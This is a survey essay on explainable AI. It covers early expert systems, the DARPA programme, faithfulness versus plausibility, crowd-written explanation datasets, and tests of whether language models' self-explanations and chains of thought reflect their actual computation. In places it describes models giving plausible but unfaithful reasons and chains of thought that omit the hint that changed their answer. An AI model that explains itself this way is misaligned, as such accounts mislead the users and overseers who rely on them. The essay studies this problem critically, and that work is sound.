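# What a good machine explanation should look like, and why explainable AI needs a target

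## Why machines are asked to explain, and why that requires a target

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of research that tries to make AI systems give people reasons for what they do. Most current systems learn from data, and what they learn is stored as a great many numbers that nobody can read as a chain of reasons. A bank or a hospital can see what such a system recommends but not why. Work on the problem began with medical computer programs in the 1970s. The name is more recent and is usually traced to a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future.

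That definition does not settle what a good explanation contains, how deep it should go or what form it should take, and researchers disagree about all three. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, complain that the field has no common definition of an explanation, no common metrics and no benchmarks. As a result, they argue, researchers produce explanations that fit some technical definition of the word but do not serve the people who receive them.

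### A refused loan

An applicant who earns $2,800 a month asks a bank for a loan. The bank runs the application through a model trained on past loans, and the model rejects it. The model would have accepted it if the applicant had earned $3,000 a month and everything else on the form had been the same. These figures come from examples in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025). Suppose also that the form lists the loan amount and the applicant's existing debts, and that the model does not use employment history.

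In AI, Martens and colleagues use "explanation" to mean something that shows why or how a system produced a specific output from a specific input. The recipient is the person who gets the explanation. Here it is the applicant, but in other cases it could be a loan officer, an engineer at the bank or a regulator.

If the bank's model were a short list of rules, anyone could read the reason for the refusal off the list. Many models cannot be read that way, so a second program has to work out afterwards what drove the output. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. One common type, feature attribution, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Income might get a large negative score, debts a small negative one, and the size of the loan a score near zero. Another type, the counterfactual explanation, states what would have had to be different for the output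 to be different, such as "With an income of $3,000 you would have got the loan."

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also produce explanations in ordinary words. Many write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. If the bank used a language model to assess applications, the chain of thought might compare the applicant's income with their debts and end in a refusal. A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer, such as the paragraph it generates when the applicant asks why they were refused. Either text may read well without matching the computation that led to the refusal.

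Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its output. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the explanation seems to people. An explanation can have one without the other. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a refusal letter cites "employment stability". Most applicants would find that reasonable, but it is unfaithful if the model never used employment history. Gilpin and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an image meant to show which parts of a cancer scan most influenced the model highlights the hospital's name. Nobody would accept that as a medical reason, but it is faithful because the model has learned to go by where the scan was taken.

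### What people want explanations for

Demand for machine explanations has grown as AI systems have come to influence decisions about people's health, money and liberty. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) call explainable behaviour critical in high-stakes areas such as health and criminal justice. They also read European data protection law as giving people a right to explanations of decisions such as a refused loan.

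Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations. An explanation can make people more willing to adopt a system, justify a single decision to the person it affects, reveal faulty reasoning in time to correct it, and help engineers improve the model and its training. Over a longer period, it can also help everyone involved learn something about the business, the model or the world.

At the bank, these purposes call for different explanations. A manager deciding whether to adopt the model needs a summary of the whole model to check that its patterns agree with what the credit department already knows. The applicant needs an explanation of one refusal. If a clerk typed $2,800 when the payslip showed $3,800, the applicant needs to see the income figure that went into the model, because a general remark about the importance of income wouldn't reveal the mistake. An engineer looking for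 faults in the training data will learn little from one case and will want thousands.

Learning about the world is harder still. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and note that even data scientists with experience in causal inference confuse the two. The model may rely on income only because income correlated with repayment in the bank's old records. In that case, another $200 a month would change the output but might not make the applicant a safer borrower. A perfectly faithful explanation of the model answers the first question but not the second.

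Some of the purposes conflict. The sentence about $3,000 helps the applicant, but it also reveals the bank's threshold, which the bank may consider proprietary. A bank that mainly wants customers to accept its decisions has little reason to choose explanations that expose its errors. Gilpin and colleagues worry that explanations chosen this way can lead people to trust a system that isn't trustworthy.

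Different people also need different explanations outside lending. Gilpin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car's software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the manoeuvre saved a life, and a court wants the rules behind the decision so that it can assign responsibility for the damage. Martens and colleagues describe a case in which the wrong kind of explanation does harm. A judge consults a model that predicts a low risk of reoffending, but the explanation lists unstable employment, lack of community support and a criminal record as the most important features, and the judge throws out a plea agreement because of this list. The list might have helped an engineer check the model, but it was a poor explanation to give a judge.

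### True traces that explained too little

The first generation of AI systems had an advantage over the bank's model because people had written their rules by hand. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised physicians on treating infections by chaining if-then rules that its builders drew from medical experts. The builders wanted it to give reasons because, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, both experts and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

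When MYCIN asked the physician a question, the physician could type WHY, and the explanation facility would look up the rule that needed the answer and print it along with the goal it served. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reproduces a session about a patient with meningitis in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The first WHY brings up a rule that uses the answer to determine whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. Another brings up a rule that uses that conclusion to determine whether the patient has received steroids, and a last one brings up a rule that links steroids to the bacteria that may be causing the infection. The physician could rely on these explanations because they showed the rules the program was running.

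Clancey then tried to teach medical students from the same rules and found that the printouts helped them surprisingly little. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. That reason appeared nowhere in the program, which could prescribe correctly without it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that within months of joining the project in 1975, he wrote an essay about why the rule was so difficult to understand. Other questions had answers that were true but useless. MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another just because somebody had entered the rules in that order.

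Adding the missing reasons creates a new difficulty, because there is no natural place to stop. One can tell the student that tetracycline discolours teeth, or how the drug binds in bone, or which ions take part, and so on down to the theory of chemical bonds. "There are arbitrarily many levels of detail in a causal explanation," Clancey wrote, and the right level depends on what the explanation is for and what the student already knows. For some purposes, an explanation doesn't even have to be true. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by picturing the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists later discredited this explanation, but Clancey still considered it a useful memory aid.

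Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, reached a similar view through a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program could translate its own code, and a record of its run, into English. A physician who asked how it had allowed for a patient's thyroid condition would read that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The lists were internal bookkeeping. The explanation only implied the one medically important fact, that the program was about to lower the dose, and gave no reason for lowering it. Swartout compared the program to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder does.

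Swartout granted the trace one merit. It comes straight from the code, so it always matches what the program does. Explanations that a programmer writes in advance can become wrong, since anyone may change the program and forget to change the text. Swartout's alternative was to have a second program write the dosing program from medical facts and general principles, and keep a record of how it did so. A physician who asked why the system wanted a potassium level could then read that low potassium, like digitalis itself, makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. The loan applicant needs the same kind of explanation. A trace would show the line "income below $3,000: refuse", and the applicant would naturally ask why the bank set the limit at $3,000.

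Hand-written rules proved too brittle for the real world, and the learned models that replaced them had no rules to print. In response, DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran the research for four years from 2017, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Eleven teams built explainable learning systems, and DARPA funded another team to study the psychology of explanation. Clancey was a member of that team, some 35 years after he analysed MYCIN's rules, according to his *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. DARPA had hoped the team would turn psychological theories into a computational model of explanation that a machine could use. Gunning and colleagues report that this proved too ambitious, and the team delivered descriptive models instead. Its literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019),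 cited research by Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo showing that a learner's goals determine what counts as a good explanation, which is close to what Clancey had concluded from the tetracycline rule.

Without a theory to guide it, the programme measured several things at once. Gunning and Aha held that one must judge an explanation by how it helps its user, and proposed measuring the user's satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance and appropriate trust. An improvement in one of these need not bring an improvement in the others. In the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, the programme's later manager, summarises user studies with about 12,700 participants, which found that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was difficult enough for the help to matter.

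### What a target is

MYCIN's explanation facility did what its designers had specified, but Clancey and Swartout objected to the specification itself. Every explaining system has a specification, even if it is unwritten, because somebody decides what the system should produce. A target explanation is the explanation that the system's builders want it to produce, or the one they score its output against.

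The decision is hard to avoid with learned systems. A learning system improves by imitating examples or by raising a score, so a programmer who wants it to learn to explain has to supply examples of good explanations or a way to score them. Comparing two methods also requires a standard. Suppose one method gives the loan applicant a chart with a score for each part of the application, and another gives the sentence about $3,000. The chart covers more of what went into the decision, while the sentence is shorter and gives the applicant something to aim for. Which method is better depends on what the explanation is supposed to do, and someone has to decide that first.

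A target can be a set of examples. The bank could collect a thousand refusal letters by its best loan officers and train a system to write letters like them. The system's letters would probably be clear and tactful, but they would give the reasons a loan officer would have had for refusing, which may have nothing to do with what happened inside the model.

The target can instead be a measurable standard. The bank might ask applicants who have read the explanation to predict the model's output for incomes of $2,900 and $3,100, and count the correct answers. This makes training and comparison straightforward, but a score can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. If the bank scored explanations by how satisfied applicants felt afterwards, training would tend to produce soothing letters, some of which would be false.

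The target can also be a procedure, which fixes the steps and accepts whatever comes out of them. MYCIN's rule look-up was one example. For the loan, a procedure could find and report the smallest change to the application that would reverse the refusal. This still leaves decisions open. A smaller loan might also have led to an acceptance, so to identify the smallest change, somebody has to decide how a given cut in the loan compares with $200 more in income. Martens and colleagues show how a dishonest bank could exploit this freedom. It could tell a woman that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would together have got her approved, and leave out that the model would have approved a man with the same application.

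### Methods without an agreed goal

In *Position*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, building methods before agreeing on goals or tests. Their evidence comes from surveys of papers and of people.

The explainability papers came from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. After a keyword filter on the abstracts, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out the relevant papers and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. Of the 617 papers that remained, 77% proposed a new method. Only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability, and only 11% included a study with human users, while 56% tested faithfulness.

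These percentages are rough. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, a disagreement rate about as large as the 11% figures. The language model also recorded only what each paper claimed to do. About half of the papers were mainly about models designed to be readable from the start, where the need to verify a separate explanation hardly arises. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. A smaller check on one computer vision conference and one language processing conference found user studies in nearly a fifth of the relevant papers and even fewer formal definitions. Still, only a very large error would overturn the main finding that many papers offer a method but few define what the method is for.

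In the other survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues received 43 responses. They excluded nine people who used only readable models and reported on the remaining 34, researchers and practitioners with direct experience of post-hoc methods. Of these, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had trouble explaining the results to end users. Together they had used 40 distinct methods, and they more often chose a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%). Yet about three quarters said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The sample is small, about 70% of it came from academia, and the researchers acknowledge that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to respond. Still, the reported benefit is hard to read as a success when nearly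 half the group did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

Faithfulness is a popular test of explanations, but researchers measure it in several ways. For saliency maps, which mark the important parts of an image, they have scrambled the model to see whether the map changes, altered the marked parts to see whether the model's output changes, and retrained the model without those parts. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a method can pass some of these tests and fail others, so careful researchers may disagree about whether it is faithful.

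Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer people who would rather keep developing methods. One objection is that many existing methods are broken, so it would be better to drop them and try new ones than to waste effort building foundations on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations are the goals and evaluations that any future method would have to meet, not necessarily theorems about existing methods. Another objection is that quick, unrigorous methods give practitioners something useful now. They reply that settled principles will bring larger and more lasting gains. This reply is weaker because it is a forecast, and their own respondents mostly said that the methods had helped.

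The most interesting objection is that deep learning's methods came before its theory, which is still incomplete, so research on explanation could proceed the same way. The reply is that deep learning always had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could measure whether predictions were getting more accurate, and research on explanation has no such signal. This seems right, and it narrows the dispute, because trial and error can make a lot of progress without a theory only if there is some way to tell a better result from a worse one.

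Moshkovitz and colleagues do not ask researchers to stop working on methods, and their criticism does not cover research into the insides of models for the sake of science. They leave a formal definition of explanation, which they call the field's "holy grail", as an open problem, and they doubt that any single benchmark could serve every task. To work out what an explanation is, they suggest that machine-learning researchers turn to philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, including Tim Miller's account of how people explain things to one another.

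## The view that machines should explain as people do

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers of explaining machines should start from how people explain things to one another. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people produce and judge explanations, and complained that researchers in explainable AI mostly ignored this literature and relied on their own intuitions. Miller describes this situation with a borrowed phrase, "the inmates running the asylum", because the researchers understand their models far better than any layperson does, which in Miller's view makes them poor judges of what a layperson will find useful.

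The best argument for the view is that people have long-held habits about what counts as an explanation, and it is surely easier to change the machine than those habits. People readily ascribe human traits to machines, so Miller expects them to want a machine's reasons in the terms they use for human behaviour. If a bank's system refuses a loan, an explanation that ignores these habits can fail to satisfy the applicant even if every number in it is correct.

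### What people expect of an explanation

Miller's review yields four findings, all of which apply to the loan. The first is that people ask contrastive questions. Someone who asks why an event happened usually means why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. The applicant's foil is probably approval, and the sentence about $3,000 directly addresses it. But an applicant whose sister got a loan of the same size from the same bank has a different foil and wants to know how the two applications differed. People often don't state the foil, so a machine has to guess it or ask.

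People also expect an explainer to select only a few causes. The complete causes of the refusal would include the bank's old loan records, the way its engineers trained the model and whatever keeps the applicant's income at $2,800. Miller finds that people pick one or two causes out of a sometimes infinite number, and that certain biases influence the choice. Psychologists have found, for example, that people favour causes that are recent, surprising, intentional or immoral (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024, *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*). These preferences can mislead. If the applicant took on a new debt last month, a person explaining the refusal would be tempted to mention the debt, even if income almost entirely determined the model's decision.

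People find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Suppose the bank wrote that most past borrowers with incomes under $3,000 had fallen behind on their payments. The applicant would want to know why they fell behind and what that had to do with this application. According to Miller, a statistical generalisation does not satisfy people unless it comes with an explanation of what causes the pattern, for instance that the monthly payments take up too much of a small income. The bank's model, however, may contain only a correlation from old records. Adding the cause would then improve the letter by Miller's standard while citing something that played no part in the refusal.

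Finally, explanations are social. Miller describes them as a transfer of knowledge in a conversation, based on what the explainer thinks the other person believes. In an example from Kunz and Kuhlmann, someone who is asked why Bert is wearing shorts answers that he is in Malta, and leaves out that Malta is warm. Similarly, a loan applicant who suspects they were rejected because of a recent job change needs to hear that employment history made no difference, while a loan officer who knows what the model uses doesn't need to be told.

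On this view, the bank should tell the applicant something like "We turned you down because your income of $2,800 a month is too low for this loan. At $3,000 we would have approved it. Your job history made no difference." The applicant should then be able to ask a follow-up question.

### From annotators to a training target

Researchers in language processing paid people to write explanations and used these as a training target. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) did this for natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. The SNLI collection already held about 570,000 labelled pairs, and Camburu and colleagues had 6,325 crowd workers write reasons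 for the labels.

In one item, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker saw both sentences and the label, contradiction. Workers were asked to highlight the words that mattered, and for a contradiction they had to mark at least one word in each sentence, such as "stick" and "empty-handed". They then had to write an explanation using at least half of the marked words, plus some others to link them. This worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Software in the browser rejected explanations that were shorter than three words or merely copied one of the sentences.

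Camburu and colleagues then trained a neural network on the pairs, the labels and the explanations together. The network reads the two sentences, predicts a label, and generates an explanation one word at a time. Training adjusts it to reduce a single number, the loss:

total loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

The label loss is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The explanation loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to each word the worker wrote. For the item above, the network does well if it gives "hands" a high probability after "Holds a stick implies using". Because a sum over a dozen words would outweigh the single label, the weight α balances the two losses, and 0.6 gave the most accurate labels. The target at each step is the worker's next word, so a text that made the same point in different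 words would have a high loss.

The network's labels stayed about 84% accurate, the same as those of a network without explanations. But when Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 test items by hand, they found only 35% of the explanations correct where the label was right. Explanations were better from networks that wrote the explanation first and then derived the label from it alone. The best of these got 64% of its explanations right, but its label accuracy fell to about 82%.

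Scoring the explanations was harder than training the network. A standard measure called BLEU compares two texts by counting the runs of words they share. Camburu and colleagues found that the network's explanations scored 22.4 against the workers' texts, while one worker's explanations scored 22.5 against those of two others. By this measure, the network's explanations were about as close to the human texts as another person's were, even though most of them were wrong. Camburu and colleagues gave up on the measure and graded by hand. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that later researchers were still drawing 50 to 100 of the human explanations at random and comparing them with a system's output by eye.

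The dataset's one clear success is showing that asking for a human-style explanation can expose a shortcut that a correct label would hide. Systems can often guess SNLI labels without understanding anything, because certain words give the answer away. "Nobody" and "sleeping", for example, appear mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained a network on the hypothesis alone, and it got 66 of 100 labels right but fewer than 7 of 100 explanations. But asking for an explanation cannot show that the explanation had anything to do with the label. In the network that produced both, one component selected the label and another generated text to go with it.

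Developers of current language models rarely need datasets of this kind to get explanations. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that these models learn from text full of people explaining things, in forums, textbooks and elsewhere, and that later training on instructions and human feedback shapes what the models take from it. To see which human habits had carried over, they chose 200 instructions that seemed to call for an explanation from a public collection with answers written by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Three raters examined the answers, and at least two of them found an explanation in 137 of the 200.

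These explanations looked much like the ones people give. Many named only some of the contributing causes, and many used illustrations, such as explaining a division by cutting up a pizza. The paper gives two sets of counts, and in both, each habit appears in between two fifths and two thirds of the explanations. Subjective or misleading explanations were rare. GPT-4 also tended to explain itself when the raters said they would have done so for a friend, though it explained mathematics and code more often than they would have.

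### Defects in the human standard

If machines learn to explain as people do, they will reproduce the faults in human explanations. Camburu and colleagues found that about 11% of the explanations they collected followed empty templates, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and had workers rewrite them. They also graded a sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and found an overall error rate of just under 10%. The rate was close to 20% for entailment pairs, where workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave only one of several reasons.

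Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) applied a stricter test in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* They sampled explanations from e-SNLI (entailment pairs only) and from two sets of multiple-choice science questions, WorldTree and QASC. Researchers trained in the field translated each explanation into formal logic and checked whether the correct answer followed from it. On average, only 42% were valid arguments, and about half of the valid ones contained something unnecessary.

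| Verdict on the explanation | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, nothing superfluous | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| Valid, with superfluous premises | 27% | 8% | 31% |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would repair it | 39% | 22% | 18% |
| Logical error | 6% | 18% | 10% |
| No discernible argument | 16% | 35% | 10% |

These figures are approximate. The paper reports a sample of 100 explanations per dataset, but its percentages fit a sample of about 50. Also, two annotators who judged the same items agreed only 72% of the time.

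Some of the invalid explanations also seem perfectly good. In one WorldTree question, the task is to identify which trait of bean plants is unaffected by changes in the environment, and the answer is the type of seed. The explanation is that seed type is inherited and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. To make this valid, Valentino and colleagues had to read "acquired" as "only acquired", and then add the premise that anything affected by a change in the environment is affected by the environment. No child in a science class would need that last premise stated. Leaving it out is the selectivity that Miller describes, and listeners supply it without noticing, as they do the warmth of Malta.

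About 68% of the explanations pass if all missing premises are allowed. The rest have more serious faults. For example, a QASC worker explained why plants need animals for reproduction by saying that plants require seed dispersal and that animals probably disperse seeds, which doesn't show that plants need animals. Many explanations also fail by Miller's own standard. Valentino and colleagues checked whether the explanations of the multiple-choice questions gave any reason to prefer the right answer to its plausible rivals, and found that 27% of those in WorldTree and 49% of those in QASC did not. Software generated QASC's wrong answers, and some of them are defensible, which partly explains its failure rate.

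In other datasets, people mark evidence instead of writing sentences. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested six of these datasets, including e-SNLI, by keeping only the words or sentences that people had marked in each text. If the marked part is sufficient, a model should remain about as confident in its prediction as it was with the full text. The models often did not, and on five of the six datasets the marked evidence was less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested, than for much simpler models.

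In two of their examples, this happens for different reasons. In the first, the annotators were at fault. They marked the evidence that an album called *No Way Out* came out in 1997 but left out the album's title, so the model could not link the date to the album. In the second, the premise has a man who "sits" on a couch, the hypothesis has him "laying" on it, and an annotator marked only those two words. Any reader can see the contradiction, but the model's confidence collapsed, so it had evidently relied on something else.

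Carton and colleagues also found that in four of the six datasets, a model given only the text people had marked could give more correct answers than one given the full text. Human evidence can therefore point to the right answer without reliably showing what a model relies on. At the bank, a loan officer who underlines the debts on an application may similarly be pointing to a sound reason to refuse it, even though the model relied on the income.

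Machines have also caught up with the people who wrote the examples. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2021) compared explanations written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with those in e-SNLI and two datasets of commonsense questions. In one of the commonsense datasets, annotators had followed instructions to explain why the other answers were wrong as well, much as Miller would advise. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that GPT-3's explanations were already competitive with the crowdsourced ones. If so, scoring a newer model by how closely its explanations resemble the crowdsourced ones could penalise it for writing better ones.

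Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, therefore declined to treat human text as the gold standard. They collected about 26,000 explanations from seven people and six language models, who answered multiple-choice questions and explained their choices. The questions covered commonsense reasoning, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading. To judge the explanations, they wrote a rubric like those teachers use for essays. An evaluator first checks that an explanation contains at least a choice and a reason for it, and places it a level higher if it also offers evidence. The evaluator then checks qualities such as grammar, conciseness, coherence and the plausibility of the evidence. Two human experts and GPT-4o scored 920 of the explanations with the rubric.

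Few explanations were judged bad, and those by people and models had different faults. Almost all of the models' bad explanations lacked conciseness. For example, one model had to identify the fallacy in an attempt to get someone to eat his dinner. Its explanation correctly identified an appeal to emotion but also repeated the whole menu. Bad human explanations mostly lacked coherence, although the three professionals among the writers, who had experience in language assessment, made grammatical mistakes more often. GPT-4o's scores call for caution because it had written some of the explanations it scored. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues tried to limit its bias by having it check individual points of the rubric instead of giving an overall verdict.

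The rubric is probably a better target than crowdsourced sentences, since an explanation can meet it in any wording. But Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left out fidelity to the system's inner workings because they wanted a rubric that would suit any task and any author. A refusal letter that cited the applicant's job history could therefore earn full marks for being concise, coherent and plausible, even if job history played no part in the decision.

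### Sounding right about a different process

People are often wrong about why they did something, which is a deeper flaw in their explanations than bad logic. The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned its position. Kunz and Kuhlmann make a similar point about prejudice, which can influence a decision and yet be missing from the reasons people give for it. A loan officer who distrusts applicants from a certain part of town may sincerely write that they were rejected because their debts were too high. A machine trained on that officer's letters will learn which reasons loan officers consider respectable, rather than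 what drove the decisions.

The main objection to this view is that a machine that copies human explanations learns to sound right about a process it does not share. The e-SNLI workers received the label and wrote why it was correct, rather than trying to report how they had reached a decision. A network that imitates them therefore learns what people say in favour of an answer, regardless of what led the network to that answer. Language models that learn to explain from ordinary text are in much the same position.

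For example, Kunz and Kuhlmann asked a model for the sum of 1/7, 1/17 and 0.54. It answered 0.8117, but the correct result is about 0.742. Asked to explain, it replied that the two fractions come to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 gives 0.8117. Both steps are wrong, and the second does not even follow from the first, but the reply has the form of a worked solution. Current models would be unlikely to get such a sum wrong, but better arithmetic does not show that a model's account of its steps matches the steps it took. The next view takes up the tests researchers have devised to check this.

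We accept people's explanations even though they share the problem, but this gives only limited support for accepting similar explanations from machines. Listeners know a good deal about how people decide, so they can suspect a loan officer of prejudice and press for more. They have no such background knowledge of the bank's model, and an explanation in familiar human terms may lead them to assume that the model decides as a person would.

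Defenders of human-style explanation have two better replies. One is to separate two jobs, as Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) do in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. In their account, ordinary explainable AI explains how a model arrived at its output, which engineers and auditors need to know. For the people who have to act on the output, they propose Explanatory AI, which explains why the output makes sense. In one of their examples, a loan officer uses a report on the model's features for the regulator and a narrative explanation for the applicant.

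Their evidence that people want the narrative comes from interviews with six AI experts and six nursing staff in German home care. They also observed the nursing staff at work. The nursing staff wanted explanations that sounded like advice from a colleague, and none asked how an algorithm worked. The group is small, and people who have never received a useful account of an algorithm may not think to ask for one.

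By itself, this reply would concede the objection, since a reason can make sense without being the one the model used. Meske and colleagues therefore distinguish plausibility from four other qualities: fidelity to the model or other source the explanation claims to represent, factual truth, agreement with professional knowledge, and usefulness for acting responsibly. They allow an explanation to leave things out, but never to assert a reason that its source does not support. The letter to the applicant may therefore omit the small effect of existing debts, but it must not give job history as a ground for refusal. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what the model relied on, and a well-written narrative does not supply that knowledge. Meske and colleagues also leave domain experts and the organisation running the system to decide which factors an explanation must always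 mention. In the loan case, that organisation is the bank, which may prefer not to disclose some of them.

The other reply is to keep the human style and tie it to evidence the recipient can check. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, reached this position through a study of fake product reviews. They interviewed ten people, all with university degrees, about how they spot a fake. The interviewees trusted short reviews in plain words and reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. They distrusted long, polished reviews and repeated urging to buy. Naveed and colleagues put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which then classified reviews as real or fake and explained each verdict in the interviewees' terms. One explanation mentioned that a reviewer had bought the same item as a Christmas present for a daughter and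 a birthday present for a son.

They then showed 166 online shoppers six reviews, each with two explanations side by side. One was ChatGPT's text and the other highlighted the words that had most influenced a classifier. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better), the text averaged 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. It also did better on persuasiveness (1.04) and mental effort (0.83). The preference is large, but these ratings probably measure a single preference several times. Satisfaction and ease of understanding, for instance, correlated at about 0.99, so the shoppers hardly told them apart.

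The comparison also favoured the text for reasons that have little to do with human style. The highlighting came from a different classifier, and real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so single words explain little in this task. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the study cannot show how shoppers would have reacted to a fluent defence of a wrong verdict. ChatGPT was told to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", not to reproduce the classifier's own logic. The cues were also fallible. One interviewee admitted to having believed that fake reviews were long and polished, but had since learned that they often are not. People may like an explanation built on such beliefs partly because it repeats their mistakes.

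Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceptions and did not test faithfulness. They describe a dilemma between explanations that are faithful to the model but mean nothing to readers, and explanations that readers understand but that may have little to do with the model. They propose judging an explanation by how well it fits both the model's decision and evidence in the world. The explanation would give its reasons in prose and include highlights, tables of evidence or contrasting cases so that readers can check them. Some of the shoppers had asked for something similar, including one who wanted short notes beside the highlighted words to say why they mattered.

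For the loan, this would mean keeping the letter in ordinary language and attaching the income figure the model used, so that the applicant can compare it with a payslip. The bank could also add the result of rerunning the application with an income of $3,000. Both additions give the applicant a way to find out that the letter is wrong, which no collection of human explanations can provide. Loan officers' letters can still teach a machine how to address an applicant and how much to leave out, but not what decided the case.

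## The view that an explanation must report what the model computed

People who hold that explanations must be faithful think that a tactful, coherent explanation still fails if it is wrong about what decided the case. On their view, the bank should tell the applicant that the model rejected the application mainly because of the $2,800 income, and that existing debts counted slightly against it, because that is what the model computed. The letter does not have to argue that income is a good reason to refuse anyone, since that question is about the bank's policy, not the computation.

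Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, support this view with the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction about reoffending and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned. They argue that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst thing to give this judge, because it removes the reason to ask how the model reached its prediction. With no explanation, the judge would at least know that something was missing. A false explanation could similarly mislead the loan applicant. If it blames job history when the modelَs decision depended on income, the applicant may spend two years in a steady job, apply again on the same income and be rejected again.

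Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People's ratings measure plausibility, and so does any comparison with human-written explanations. Researchers also cannot infer faithfulness from an explanation's usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

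### Tests that leave people's opinions out

The most common test removes the evidence that an explanation cites. If the explanation of the refusal cites income, a tester blanks out the income field and runs the application again. Researchers call an explanation comprehensive if removing the cited evidence changes the output a lot. Carton and colleagues ran the complementary test, for sufficiency, which keeps only the cited evidence.

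In the scrambling test for saliency maps, researchers replace the numbers the model learned in training with random ones. If the map looks much the same afterwards, it cannot have depended on what the model learned. The test can only rule explanations out, because a map that changes may still highlight the wrong parts of the input.

Testers often check self-explanations and chains of thought by adding a hint to a question. They ask the model the question with and without the hint, and keep the cases in which the hint changes the answer. A faithful account should mention the hint in those cases, because it made the difference. Miles Turpin and colleagues applied this method to chains of thought in 2023. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) describes a typical version, in which the tester adds a phrase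 such as "I think the answer is (A)". The model's answer changes, but its chain of thought often doesn't mention the phrase. According to Doi and colleagues, studies from 2025 suggest that reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, are more faithful than earlier models but could still improve.

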